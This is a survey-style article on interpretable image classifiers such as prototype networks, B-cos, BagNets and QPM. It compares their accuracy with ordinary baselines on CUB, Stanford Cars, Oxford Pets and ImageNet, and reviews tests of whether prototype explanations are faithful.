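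The number of parts affects accuracy. Using only one part per species gives the shortest explanations, but it lowers OPAL's accuracy on CUB from 85.6% to 81.3%, 2.9 points below the baseline. On Pets, one part per breed works slightly better than five.

### Copied scores and different pretraining

Carretero and colleagues took some of the results for older designs in OPAL's comparison from earlier publications that used other backbones. ProtoPNet's 79.2% on CUB is the same figure that Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 for ResNet-34. It is 5.0 points below ConvNeXt-Tiny, but only 3.1 points below its own baseline.

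Pretraining can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Some prototype networks, including ProtoTree with its ResNet-50, start from a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs labelled by species. Such a backbone has learned to distinguish species before it is trained on CUB, so its results aren't comparable with those of a baseline pretrained only on ImageNet.

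ProtoPool's results show how much can depend on such choices. In OPAL's comparison, it scores 85.5% on CUB, 1.3 points above the baseline. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained it on a ResNet-50 with only ImageNet pretraining, it scored 79.4%, 7.2 points below their baseline. The change of pretraining explains part of the drop, but they could not reproduce the published result with iNaturalist pretraining either. PIP-Net shows a smaller drop. It is level with the baseline on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 4.6 points below it on Norrenbrock and colleagues' ResNet-50.

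| Difference from the baseline on CUB (points) | Carretero and colleagues | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | +1.3 | −7.2 |
| PIP-Net | +0.1 | −4.6 |

Reruns are also biased, because researchers presenting a new design have little reason to spend weeks tuning someone else's. Norrenbrock and colleagues' own classifier was only 1.5 points below the baseline on CUB and 0.3 below on Cars. The true accuracy loss from using ProtoPool or PIP-Net on a well-trained ResNet-50 is probably smaller than in these reruns, but I would be surprised if it were zero.

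Cropping raises similar doubts about a more recent rerun. Lin and Wright trained ProtoPNet on DenseNet-161 and got 76.1%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 80.1% with cropped photographs and 75.7% with full ones. Lin and Wright don't say whether they cropped theirs, but their score is close to the full-photograph result, which suggests that they did not. Their own design, DAPL, did clearly better than their ProtoPNet, reaching 81.6%, or 81.7% with the penalty on background matches. They trained no ordinary DenseNet-161, so their results don't show whether DAPL matches one. The 2019 baseline on that backbone scored 82.2%, but on cropped photographs.

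Cropping the images can alone raise accuracy by as much as many of the disputed differences between networks with and without prototypes. It added 4 to 6 points to the accuracy of the 2019 ProtoPNets. Of the two ResNet-50 baselines from Norrenbrock's group, the one using cropped images scored 2.7 points higher.

### How much tuning explains

Training settings affect prototype networks as well as baselines. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), including Rudin, asked whether newer prototype designs were more accurate because of their new ideas or because their developers had tuned them better. They rebuilt several designs in a common framework called ProtoPNeXt and used an automated search to choose the training settings, with the results of earlier runs determining what to try next. Each search ran for three days on four graphics processors. They used full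 photographs and set aside a tenth of the training pictures to guide the search, so the test pictures did not influence the choice of settings.

They compared three versions on six backbones:

- the original ProtoPNet, which uses squared distance;
- the same network with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths;
- a network with cosine similarity and deformable prototypes.

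Cosine similarity improved accuracy considerably. On all six backbones, the first settings the search tried with cosine similarity gave a more accurate network than the best settings it found with squared distance. Deformable prototypes improved accuracy only a little. With cosine similarity and tuning, the otherwise unchanged 2019 design was more accurate on CUB than any earlier prototype network. Willard and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage of TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet came from cosine similarity rather than the features their designers emphasised.

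On full photographs, one of the tuned networks reached 86.2% with 253 prototypes, little more than one per species, while the single ProtoPNets of 2019 had scored at most 75.7% with 2,000. So a good part of the accuracy that ProtoPNet seemed to lose was due to its similarity measure and settings, and it could be recovered even with fewer prototypes. When Willard and colleagues tuned the networks for prototype quality as well as accuracy, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points.

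The 86.2% is also 2.3 points higher than the accuracy Zimmermann and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet-50 on full photographs. The gap is less striking because the two networks had different pretraining. The ResNet-50 in the ProtoPNeXt experiments was pretrained on iNaturalist, while the other five backbones there were pretrained only on ImageNet.

These experiments make the large losses in OPAL's comparison weaker evidence against the older designs. ProtoPNet's 10-point deficit on Pets might shrink considerably after three days of searching for better settings. Tuning can also improve ordinary networks, as the two ResNet-50 baselines show, so comparing a tuned prototype network with an untuned baseline would be just as unfair. A convincing test would use the same backbone, pretraining, cropping and amount of tuning for both networks.

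The size of the accuracy loss will remain uncertain until someone runs that test on several datasets. In comparisons with reasonably strong baselines, it ranges from almost nothing to about 7 points on CUB, and the larger figures come from reruns by the designers of rival models. Most reports of a clear gain come from comparisons in which the baseline was weak or had different pretraining.

### The distance to the best ordinary classifiers

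OPAL's best score on CUB is 86.9%, on cropped photographs. It makes about twice as many errors as PE-core, the large backbone from the DINOv3 comparison, mostly because of differences in the backbones and their pretraining. Zimmermann and colleagues' own interpretable classifier, which has a large frozen backbone, comes closer to PE-core with 88.3%.

| Best accuracy (%) | OPAL, any of nine backbones | PE-core with a linear layer |
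|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.9 | 98.7 |

On Pets, OPAL misclassifies 6.1% of the pictures and PE-core 1.3%, so OPAL makes nearly five times as many mistakes.

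## Accuracy on ImageNet and with large pretrained networks

Prototype networks suit birds and cars because the classes within each group have the same parts. ImageNet's thousand classes include dogs, typewriters and book jackets, which have no parts in common. With ten prototypes per class, ProtoPNet would need 10,000 prototypes and 10 million last-layer weights. In 2025, Norrenbrock and colleagues still left prototype networks out of their ImageNet comparison because they considered such networks inapplicable. Most of the early evidence that interpretable classifiers can handle ImageNet therefore comes from designs without prototypes.

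### Adding up evidence from small patches

The simplest of these designs is the BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of the layers that mix neighbouring positions with layers that don't. In the largest version, each feature vector depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture. A linear layer turns each patch's vector $z_p$ into evidence for class $k$, and the network averages this evidence over all $P$ patches:

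$$s_k=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_k\cdot z_p .$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 ends with the same arithmetic, but in a BagNet only the pixels inside a patch can affect that patch's vector, so a heat map of $w_k\cdot z_p$ shows exactly how much each part of the picture contributed. ProtoPNet's rectangles can't show this, because in most backbones every latent patch depends on the whole image.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes. BagNets reached 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. VGG-16, an older ordinary network, scored 90.1%, which is 2.5 points above the better BagNet. The gap to ResNet-50 must be larger, since ResNet-50 is stronger than VGG-16. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

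The heat maps showed some strange evidence. The BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber in the picture.

A BagNet ignores how parts fit together, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle. A user can also see which patches count as evidence but not why, since a deep network still computes each $z_p$. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this by using "interpretability" only for the way the network combines evidence from patches. They also doubted an early version of ProtoPNet because two patches can have similar feature vectors without any similarity that a person would recognise.

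### Layers that reduce to one matrix

B-cos networks keep the whole picture available to every layer and change the layers themselves. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds up the products. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues replace this with

$$\hat w^{\top}x\;\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1},$$

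where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is usually 2. The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction. With $B=2$, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 times the input's length, while a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09. A neuron can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble its input, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in pictures of the correct class.

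For any particular picture $x$, each layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix, so the whole network amounts to a single matrix $W(x)$, and the class scores are $W(x)x$. Böhle and colleagues removed the constant terms that ordinary layers add, so each score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual pixels. They can also display the row of $W(x)$ for a class as a colour picture, which tends to resemble the object.

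This explanation covers the entire network from pixels to score, including the part that prototype networks leave unexplained. Many ordinary networks also reduce to one matrix per picture, plus constants, but a person cannot read that matrix. To compare explanations, Böhle and colleagues put nine pictures of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right picture. The share was 90.2% for a B-cos ResNet-50 and about 27% for a popular post-hoc method applied to an ordinary ResNet-50.

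With standard training, the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 75.9% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below its baseline, and the largest loss among the 11 convolutional networks was 2.0 points. (These and all later ImageNet figures count only the highest-scoring class.) The losses were larger with newer training methods and architectures. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 5.0 points, although Böhle and colleagues point out that its designers had carefully tuned the training recipe for the ordinary version. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, but the large ones lost less than one point.

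Raising the parameter $B$ also makes this design more interpretable but slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 made the explanations clearly better at locating the right object and reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, started with an ordinary pretrained network instead of training from scratch. They set $B$ to 2, deleted the constant terms and continued training. The converted network was more accurate than the original in 5 of 12 cases, though some of those gains may come from the extra training, which the originals did not receive. They also converted CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and their captions, and came closer to its accuracy than an earlier method had.

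A B-cos explanation applies to only one image, because the matrix changes with every input. A user can't learn from it how the network distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans in general.

### Attributes first, class second

Concept bottleneck models can give that kind of general account. A backbone first predicts scores for named attributes, such as "red eye" or "striped wing", and a simple model then predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one and recalculate the prediction.

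CUB suits concept bottlenecks because its pictures are labelled for 312 attributes, but labelling over a million ImageNet pictures in the same way would be very expensive. Label-free versions get the attribute scores from a vision-language model, so they inherit its mistakes. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe the accuracy of concept bottlenecks as subpar and blame the annotations or the vision-language model. Zimmermann and colleagues write that methods which map concepts onto a frozen backbone struggle to reach competitive accuracy.

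It makes sense that the bottleneck loses accuracy, because the second stage can't separate two species that differ only in ways the listed attributes don't describe. An ordinary network or a prototype network can learn a feature for such a difference even if no one has named it.

Naming a concept also doesn't guarantee that the network detects it. Birds of one species tend to have the same attributes, so a network could predict "red eye" from the shape of the beak and still score well.

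### Five features per class

QPM drops the names but keeps the short list. It starts with an ordinary trained network, which for ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and selects 50 of them, with exactly five for each class. Norrenbrock and colleagues choose the features and the assignment together by maximising

$$\sum_{c,d} a_{c,d}\,w_{c,d}\,s_d\;-\;\sum_{d,d'} r_{d,d'}\,s_d\,s_{d'}\;+\;\sum_d b_d\,s_d .$$

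Here $s_d$ is 1 if the method selects feature $d$, and $w_{c,d}$ is 1 if it assigns that feature to class $c$. The first sum rewards features that correlate with their classes, the second penalises selecting features that resemble each other, and the third favours features that respond to a small area of the picture. No two classes may have the same five features, a constraint that is easy to satisfy because 50 features allow more than two million sets of five. For ImageNet, solving this problem takes about 11 hours on an ordinary processor.

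The method then fixes the assignment and retrains the network so that the features adapt to it. A class's score is the sum of its five feature values, so if two classes share four features, only the fifth separates them. In one example, the Rottweiler and the Doberman differ only in a feature that responds to the head. As expected, the network misclassified a Doberman whose head was out of view as a Rottweiler.

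On ImageNet, QPM, which retrains the network, scored 74.2%, 1.9 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. When Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted a last layer with about five features per class to the ordinary network's features without retraining it, accuracy fell to 58.0%. An ordinary network evidently spreads its evidence over many features, so a short explanation is accurate only if training first concentrates that evidence in a few.

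*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reduced the gap to 0.8 points. It makes more pairs of similar classes share four of their five features, and it trains all five of a class's features to respond to pictures of that class. When a prediction is uncertain, it can also output a set of classes that share the predicted class's strongest features. These sets are easy to explain but sometimes large. To include the right ImageNet class 85% of the time, they had to contain 4.6 classes on average, compared with 1.9 for a standard method without explanations.

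The features have no names, so users have to guess what each one represents from heat maps and examples. With 1,000 classes and 50 features, each feature serves 100 classes on average, so it can't be a detector for a single class. It could easily respond to several unrelated things, and Norrenbrock and colleagues say such mixed features are likely.

### Prototypes return to ImageNet

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, brought prototypes to ImageNet with much smaller losses than before. Their February 2026 design leaves the backbone frozen and has two training stages:

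1. It learns a codebook, a list of feature vectors that serve as prototypes, without using class labels. Each latent patch goes to the code with the most similar direction, and that code moves towards the patch. Janusz and colleagues recommend about ten codes per class, or 10,000 for ImageNet.
2. It freezes the codebook and trains a new last layer. This layer scores the classes in the same way as PIP-Net's, with the codes as prototypes.

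Each code ends up near the average of the patches assigned to it. Unlike a ProtoPNet prototype after projection, it isn't the vector of any particular training patch, so the user sees the training patches closest to it.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Baseline | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 67.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 79.2 |

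InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method, also keeps the backbone frozen. ProtoQuant is more accurate on all three backbones, though only barely on ConvNeXt-Large. Its accuracy loss ranges from 0.6 to 3.0 points. The transformer baseline here averages its patch vectors, as ProtoQuant requires. The usual version, which has a separate summary vector, scores 81.1%.

These scores don't guarantee short explanations. On birds, ProtoQuant scored 87.8% with the full codebook but only 67.2% when each class was limited to its ten most important prototypes. Further training after this pruning raised accuracy to 86.1%. The drop is another sign that an unadapted backbone spreads its evidence widely, so a ProtoQuant with ten prototypes per class might lose more than 3 points on ImageNet.

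### Two baselines for one ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is the only backbone that nearly all these designs use, but their baselines differ. The older of its two standard sets of ImageNet weights reaches 76.1% accuracy. The newer set, trained for longer and with more varied alterations of the images, reaches 80.9%.

| Design, with ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
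| B-cos, standard training | 75.9 | 76.1 | −0.2 |
| B-cosified, older weights | 76.5 | 76.1 | +0.4 |
| QPM | 74.2 | 76.1 | −1.9 |
| CHiQPM | 75.3 | 76.1 | −0.8 |
| B-cos, longer training | 79.5 | 80.9 | −1.4 |
| B-cosified, newer weights | 77.3 | 80.9 | −3.6 |
| ProtoQuant | 77.9 | 80.9 | −3.0 |
| InfoDisent | 67.8 | 80.9 | −13.1 |

Every design that comes within a point of its baseline is compared with the weaker baseline. Better weights improved the ordinary network by 4.8 points but its B-cosified version by only 0.8. As with the CUB results, some of the apparent match in accuracy comes from undertrained baselines.

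Interpretable models can achieve the better weights' advantage, however. Böhle and colleagues gained 3.6 points by training their B-cos ResNet-50 for 600 passes through the data instead of 90. The converted network in Arya and colleagues' experiments may have lost much of its initial advantage because its additional training was shorter and simpler than the original recipe. Leaving aside InfoDisent, I estimate from this evidence that interpretability lowers a well-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by one to four points.

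### DINO-QPM

Few groups can afford to retrain the largest pretrained networks. DINO-QPM, which Zimmermann and colleagues presented in April 2026, leaves the backbone unchanged and trains a small network on top. The backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. It divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and gives each one a vector of 768 numbers.

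DINO-QPM passes each patch vector separately through the same four-layer network to produce 512 new features, then averages these over the picture. It uses the QPM procedure to select 50 features and assign five to each class, then retrains the network with this assignment fixed. A penalty on the feature values tends to make most of them zero at most positions, which keeps the heat maps compact.

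The explanation has the same form as QPM's. For example, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features. The fifth feature for Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell the two species apart.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB, full photographs | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on DINOv2 | 87.9 | 91.7 |
| Four-layer network, all features | 78.1 | 92.9 |
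| DINO-QPM, 50 features, five per class | 88.3 | 94.0 |
| DINO-QPM, 40 features, four per class | 88.3 | 94.0 |

The baseline is a linear probe, a single linear layer on DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image. DINO-QPM beats it by 0.4 points on birds and 2.3 on cars. But Zimmermann and colleagues warn that their probe scores lower than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, which could combine outputs from up to four backbone layers and also use the averaged patch vectors. The lead on birds is so small that a better probe could easily reverse it.

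The four-layer network is also much larger than the probe. With hidden layers of 2,048 units, it has about 11 million weights, roughly 70 times as many. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, though. Adding layers made no measurable difference to the version that uses all its features, and that version was 10 points less accurate than DINO-QPM on birds. Accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty on feature values, perhaps because the penalty suppresses responses to the background. If so, this constraint helps both interpretability and accuracy.

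Ordinary classifiers usually improve with a larger backbone, but DINO-QPM's accuracy on birds fell to 86.5% when Zimmermann and colleagues switched to the large version of DINOv2. They suggest that the large model's patch vectors contain too little information about the whole picture. The average patch vector's similarity to the summary vector was 43.9 for the medium-sized backbone and 2.2 for the large one, on a scale where 100 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

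If that is right, DINO-QPM needs patch vectors that include information from elsewhere in the picture. Its heat maps are less informative for the same reason. A feature may be high at the beak's position because the backbone has stored information about the whole bird there. A BagNet's design prevents this but makes it less accurate.

Large pretrained networks may also be harder to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that the features of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were less interpretable to people than those of a transformer of the same size trained on labelled images. The finding doesn't apply directly to DINO-QPM, because DINO-QPM builds new features from DINOv2's, but it suggests that better backbones won't make the first part of the computation easier to follow.

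### Prototypes that leave every prediction unchanged

EPIC, which derives prototypes from a finished classifier, loses no accuracy because it changes none of the predictions. This is possible because the transform it learns is invertible, as Carretero and colleagues note. In the simplest case, if $U$ is an invertible matrix and $z$ is the feature vector, then

$$w_k\cdot z=(U^{-\top}w_k)\cdot(Uz).$$

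The new features $Uz$ with the new weights give exactly the same score as before, so a method can search for a $U$ whose features each respond to one kind of patch, then show those patches as prototypes.

EPIC calculates the score exactly from its features, so Rudin's objection that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere doesn't apply to the arithmetic. But the last layer of an ordinary network was already an exact sum that could be checked. EPIC does nothing to make that sum short enough for a person to follow, and the few patches it displays may account for only a small part of the score. Accuracy fell to 58.0% with five unadapted features per class, which suggests how much such a display could leave out, although a well-chosen $U$ might concentrate the evidence better than the original features do.

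EPIC therefore remains a post-hoc method. If it counted as inherently interpretable, interpretable models would trivially match ordinary ones, because the two would be the same network.

InfoDisent also works on a frozen backbone, but its 13-point loss on ResNet-50 shows that it doesn't preserve the original predictions. Like Janusz and colleagues' ProtoQuant, it produces a new classifier. ProtoQuant's prototype scores determine its prediction, so, like ProtoPNet, it is inherently interpretable from the grid of feature vectors onward. Carretero and colleagues' criticism of EPIC still applies to ProtoQuant: if a method can't change the backbone, its prototypes can only be as good as the backbone's existing features.

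### How far the best ImageNet scores are

The highest ImageNet score among the interpretable designs above is ProtoQuant's 82.9% on ConvNeXt-Large. The best ordinary classifier of 2023 scored 89.5%, so ProtoQuant made about 1.6 times as many errors.

Only 1.3 points of this 6.6-point gap are between ProtoQuant and its own baseline, an ordinary ConvNeXt-Large. The other 5.4 are between that baseline and the best network, so they have nothing to do with interpretability. If ProtoQuant's drop in accuracy stayed the same on a stronger backbone, it would reach about 88%. The drop might well grow, however, since DINO-QPM became less accurate when its backbone got larger.

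## Tests of whether prototypes show what the network used

A user of ProtoPNet will naturally assume that the network matches two patches because they look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues turned this assumption into a testable condition: the network scores two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

They argue that ProtoPNet must meet this condition to count as interpretable, because pointing out a resemblance explains an identification only if the listener finds the parts similar for the same reasons. The condition fails if the network matches patches that look nothing alike, or doesn't match patches that look the same. Hoffmann and colleagues found examples of both in ProtoPNets they trained on CUB.

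### Noise that moves a head to the stomach

One experiment starts from a correctly classified photograph and one of its highest-scoring prototypes, such as a bird's head that matches the head in the photograph. The experimenters pick another place, such as the stomach, and search for faint noise $\delta$ that makes the prototype match there instead. If $g_{u,v}(x)$ is the prototype's similarity to the latent patch at row $u$ and column $v$ of picture $x$, the search maximises

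$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,v)\in T} g_{u,v}(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,v)\in S} g_{u,v}(x+\delta),$$

where $S$ contains the original positions and $T$ the new ones. On a scale from 0 to 255, no colour value may change by more than 8, which is too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network then finds the head prototype on the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had found on the real head.

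Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works by taking 200 correctly classified test pictures and trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They counted a picture as a success if at least one of the five had a higher similarity in the wrong place than in the right one. They succeeded on 99.5% of pictures with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

Neural networks in general are vulnerable to noise like this, which nobody will encounter by accident. The published examples are unusual because their labels stayed correct while their explanations became absurd. This can happen because max pooling ignores the position of a match, so a head prototype can contribute as many points when it matches the stomach as when it matches the head.

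Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that already contain such noise, is a partial remedy. It cut the success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. Prototypes usually reduce accuracy by far less. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version of adversarial training for only ten passes through the data, so a slower version might reduce accuracy less.

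An attacker could also tamper with the network instead of the picture. In *Birds Look Like Cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated attacks that manipulate a network's prototypes or plant hidden triggers in it. They concluded that prototype explanations can give users a false sense of security.

### Compression artefacts that never appear in the explanation

In the other experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all their pictures as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. The compression leaves artefacts that people barely see. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and compared test pictures of the compressed species with and without compression. In their examples, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when the artefacts were missing, and other prototypes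 often ranked highest instead.

ResNet-18 classified 80.2% of test pictures correctly when pictures of the same species were compressed as in training, but only 44.8% of the original test pictures. The two test sets differ in only half their pictures, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by about 71 points, perhaps from 80% to 9%. The same design reached only 75.8% when trained and tested on normal pictures, so the compression artefacts also seem to have made the task easier, presumably by helping the network rule out half the species.

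The display would not show users that the network relied on compression artefacts, because it would still show a wing next to a wing. Interpretable models are supposed to expose such shortcuts, like the X-ray network's use of the word "portable". A box can mark that word, but it can't isolate compression artefacts, which are spread across the whole image.

The set-up is harsher than most real datasets because the artefacts line up perfectly with the species. The evidence about similarity scores comes from selected examples, not an average over the test set. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed a random half of the pictures during training, accuracy on the two test sets differed by less than two points, and the similarities became more stable but still varied. Developers can use this fix only if they already suspect the artefact.

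Schlinge and colleagues combined milder changes, such as slightly more brightness and contrast, a little noise and blur, and light JPEG compression. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable, as expected, since it learns them from pairs of altered pictures. ProtoPNet's were less stable on pictures of ten kinds of animals than on birds or cars. The researchers suspect that ProtoPNet relies on simple features, such as colour, when the classes are easy to tell apart. They trained all their networks under less favourable conditions than the original papers did (their ProtoPNet was 70.2% accurate on CUB), so better-trained versions might be more stable.

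### Why a box may mark the wrong place

Even when a match is sensible, the display could put it in the wrong part of the picture. ProtoPNet draws its boxes as if a latent patch in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the picture. Carmichael and colleagues point out that nothing in the classifier enforces this. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid, every similarity score would stay the same, but the boxes would be in the wrong places.

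A latent patch's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. Each 3-by-3 convolution lets a feature depend on its neighbours in the layer below, and each pooling layer doubles the distance in pixels between neighbours. After VGG-19's 16 convolutions and five pooling layers, the receptive field is 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel picture. Part of this window falls outside the picture for patches near the edges, so the receptive field covers 70% of the picture's area on average. For most deeper backbones, the average is 100%.

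Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet to fix this. It takes its latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller, and shows a match by marking the latent patch's exact receptive field. Its heat map gives each pixel the highest similarity of any latent patch whose receptive field includes that pixel. PixPNet also drops the learned last layer, so each class's score is the sum of its ten similarities.

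Carmichael and colleagues tested the heat maps by starting with a picture of random pixels and restoring the real ones, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If a map is faithful, restoring a small share of the pixels should recover the image's original similarity to the prototype. They tested PixPNet's maps and maps made with ProtoPNet's method, which enlarges the similarity grid.

| Backbone | Average receptive field (% of picture) | Accuracy on full CUB photographs (%) | Pixels needed, PixPNet map (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged map (%) |
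|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, up to fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, up to fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-16, up to fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, up to fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |
| ResNeXt, up to third block | 100 | 81.8 | not listed | not listed |

PixPNet's maps are clearly better than the enlarged map. With VGG-13, the score can depend on only about a tenth of the picture, but restoring pixels in the order given by the enlarged map recovers the score only after 84% of the picture is restored.

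The table also shows that a developer who wants boxes with a strict guarantee has to give up some accuracy, as with the BagNets on ImageNet. The network with the smallest receptive field in the table is 6.4 points less accurate than the one with the largest, and the most accurate PixPNet has patches that can depend on the entire picture. Still, even the VGG-13 version is about as accurate as the single ProtoPNets of 2019 were on full photographs, and Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet is more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy.

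### What happens when the marked pixels disappear

A receptive field contains every pixel that could affect a latent patch, but many of those pixels may have almost no effect. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues measured this effect by masking the pixels that a map ranks highest, up to 2% of the picture, and recomputing the similarity. If the map is faithful, the similarity should drop sharply.

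One study compared the enlarged similarity maps of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that trace a similarity score back through the backbone. One of these methods, prototypical relevance propagation, divides the score among the features of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The study also used CUB's outlines of the birds to count how many matching patches were almost entirely on the background.

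| Network on CUB | Similarity left, enlarged map (%) | Similarity left, relevance propagation (%) | Patches off the bird, enlarged map (%) | Patches off the bird, relevance propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped | 74.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped | 71.0 | 60.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full | 95.0 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 0.5 |

The similarity figures are averages over masks of increasing size, so even a perfect map would leave some similarity.

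ProtoTree's own pictures are nearly useless by this test, since masking the regions they highlight leaves 95% of the similarity. They also make the network look worse than it is, because they show half of its matches on branches and sky, while relevance propagation shows almost all of them on the bird. The difference is much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because a bird fills most of a cropped photograph and a misplaced box still tends to land on it. Inaccurate pictures can also make a network look better than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise boxes hid a real bias, such as reliance on a watermark.

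When they extended the masking for the prototypes' source pictures, the average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, this took masking about 2% of the pixels, and for ProtoTree or ProtoPNet with VGG-19, about 7%. In a 224-by-224 picture, 2% is about the area of one grid cell. So although a latent patch can depend on the whole picture, most of its similarity to a prototype seems to come from a small area. This weakens Carmichael and colleagues' objection, at least for typical pictures, but the noise experiment used pictures deliberately made untypical.

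Using relevance propagation to produce better maps weakens the argument that these networks are explainable by design. It is a post-hoc method, with rules that its designers chose, and it resembles the saliency methods that Rudin criticised. Xu-Darme and colleagues go further and conclude that the networks are not really explainable by design, because a small distance between feature vectors doesn't guarantee a similarity that people can understand.

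Masking tests whether the marked pixels matter, but not whether the unmarked ones are irrelevant. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for that, which measures how far a change to the picture moves the prototype's box and alters its similarity. Schlinge and colleagues adapted it by adding faint noise everywhere outside the box. If the similarity was $s$ before the noise and $s'$ after it, the score for a prototype is

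$$\frac{|s-s'|}{s}.$$

A drop from 4 to 3 gives 0.25, which means a good part of the evidence came from outside the box. Schlinge and colleagues drew their boxes by relevance propagation, and these fitted PIP-Net best, ProtoPNet less well and ProtoPool worst. Relevance propagation therefore does not produce well-fitting boxes for every design. It seems to work best when different prototypes respond to clearly different places.

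### Scores based on labelled body parts

Even when a prototype's box is in the right place, it can mark a different body part in each picture. Researchers can check for this using CUB's labels for 15 body parts, without asking people to judge the explanations.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023) introduced two scores that Carmichael and colleagues also used. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that match the same part across pictures. A prototype passes if one part, such as the beak, falls inside its box in at least 80% of the pictures of its species that show that part. Stability is how often the parts inside the box stay the same when noise is added to the picture.

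| Network on CUB | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.5 | 24.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| TesNet | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| PixPNet, VGG-16, up to fifth pooling layer | 69.5 | 51.6 |

By this measure, three-quarters of ProtoPNet's prototypes don't correspond to any one part, even though the test isn't strict. Its box is always 72 by 72 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, and on a bird's head a box that size can include the beak, eye, crown and throat together. A prototype passes if any one of these parts is inside the box often enough.

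The scores also depend on how the boxes are drawn. For the PixPNet in the table, consistency falls from 69.5% to 44.1% when ProtoPNet's enlarged maps replace PixPNet's own in the same network. PixPNet's maps gave higher consistency on eight of the ten backbones that Carmichael and colleagues tried, the same on one and lower on ResNet-50. Part of ProtoPNet's poor score may therefore come from its boxes rather than its prototypes.

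Nauta and colleagues evaluated PIP-Net with a related score, purity, which measures whether a prototype's ten closest training patches show the same part. Schlinge and colleagues instead checked prototypes over the whole test set and found that PIP-Net's agreed with body parts much less than their purity had suggested. The gallery of patches that PIP-Net shows users could mislead them in the same way if it contains only the best matches.

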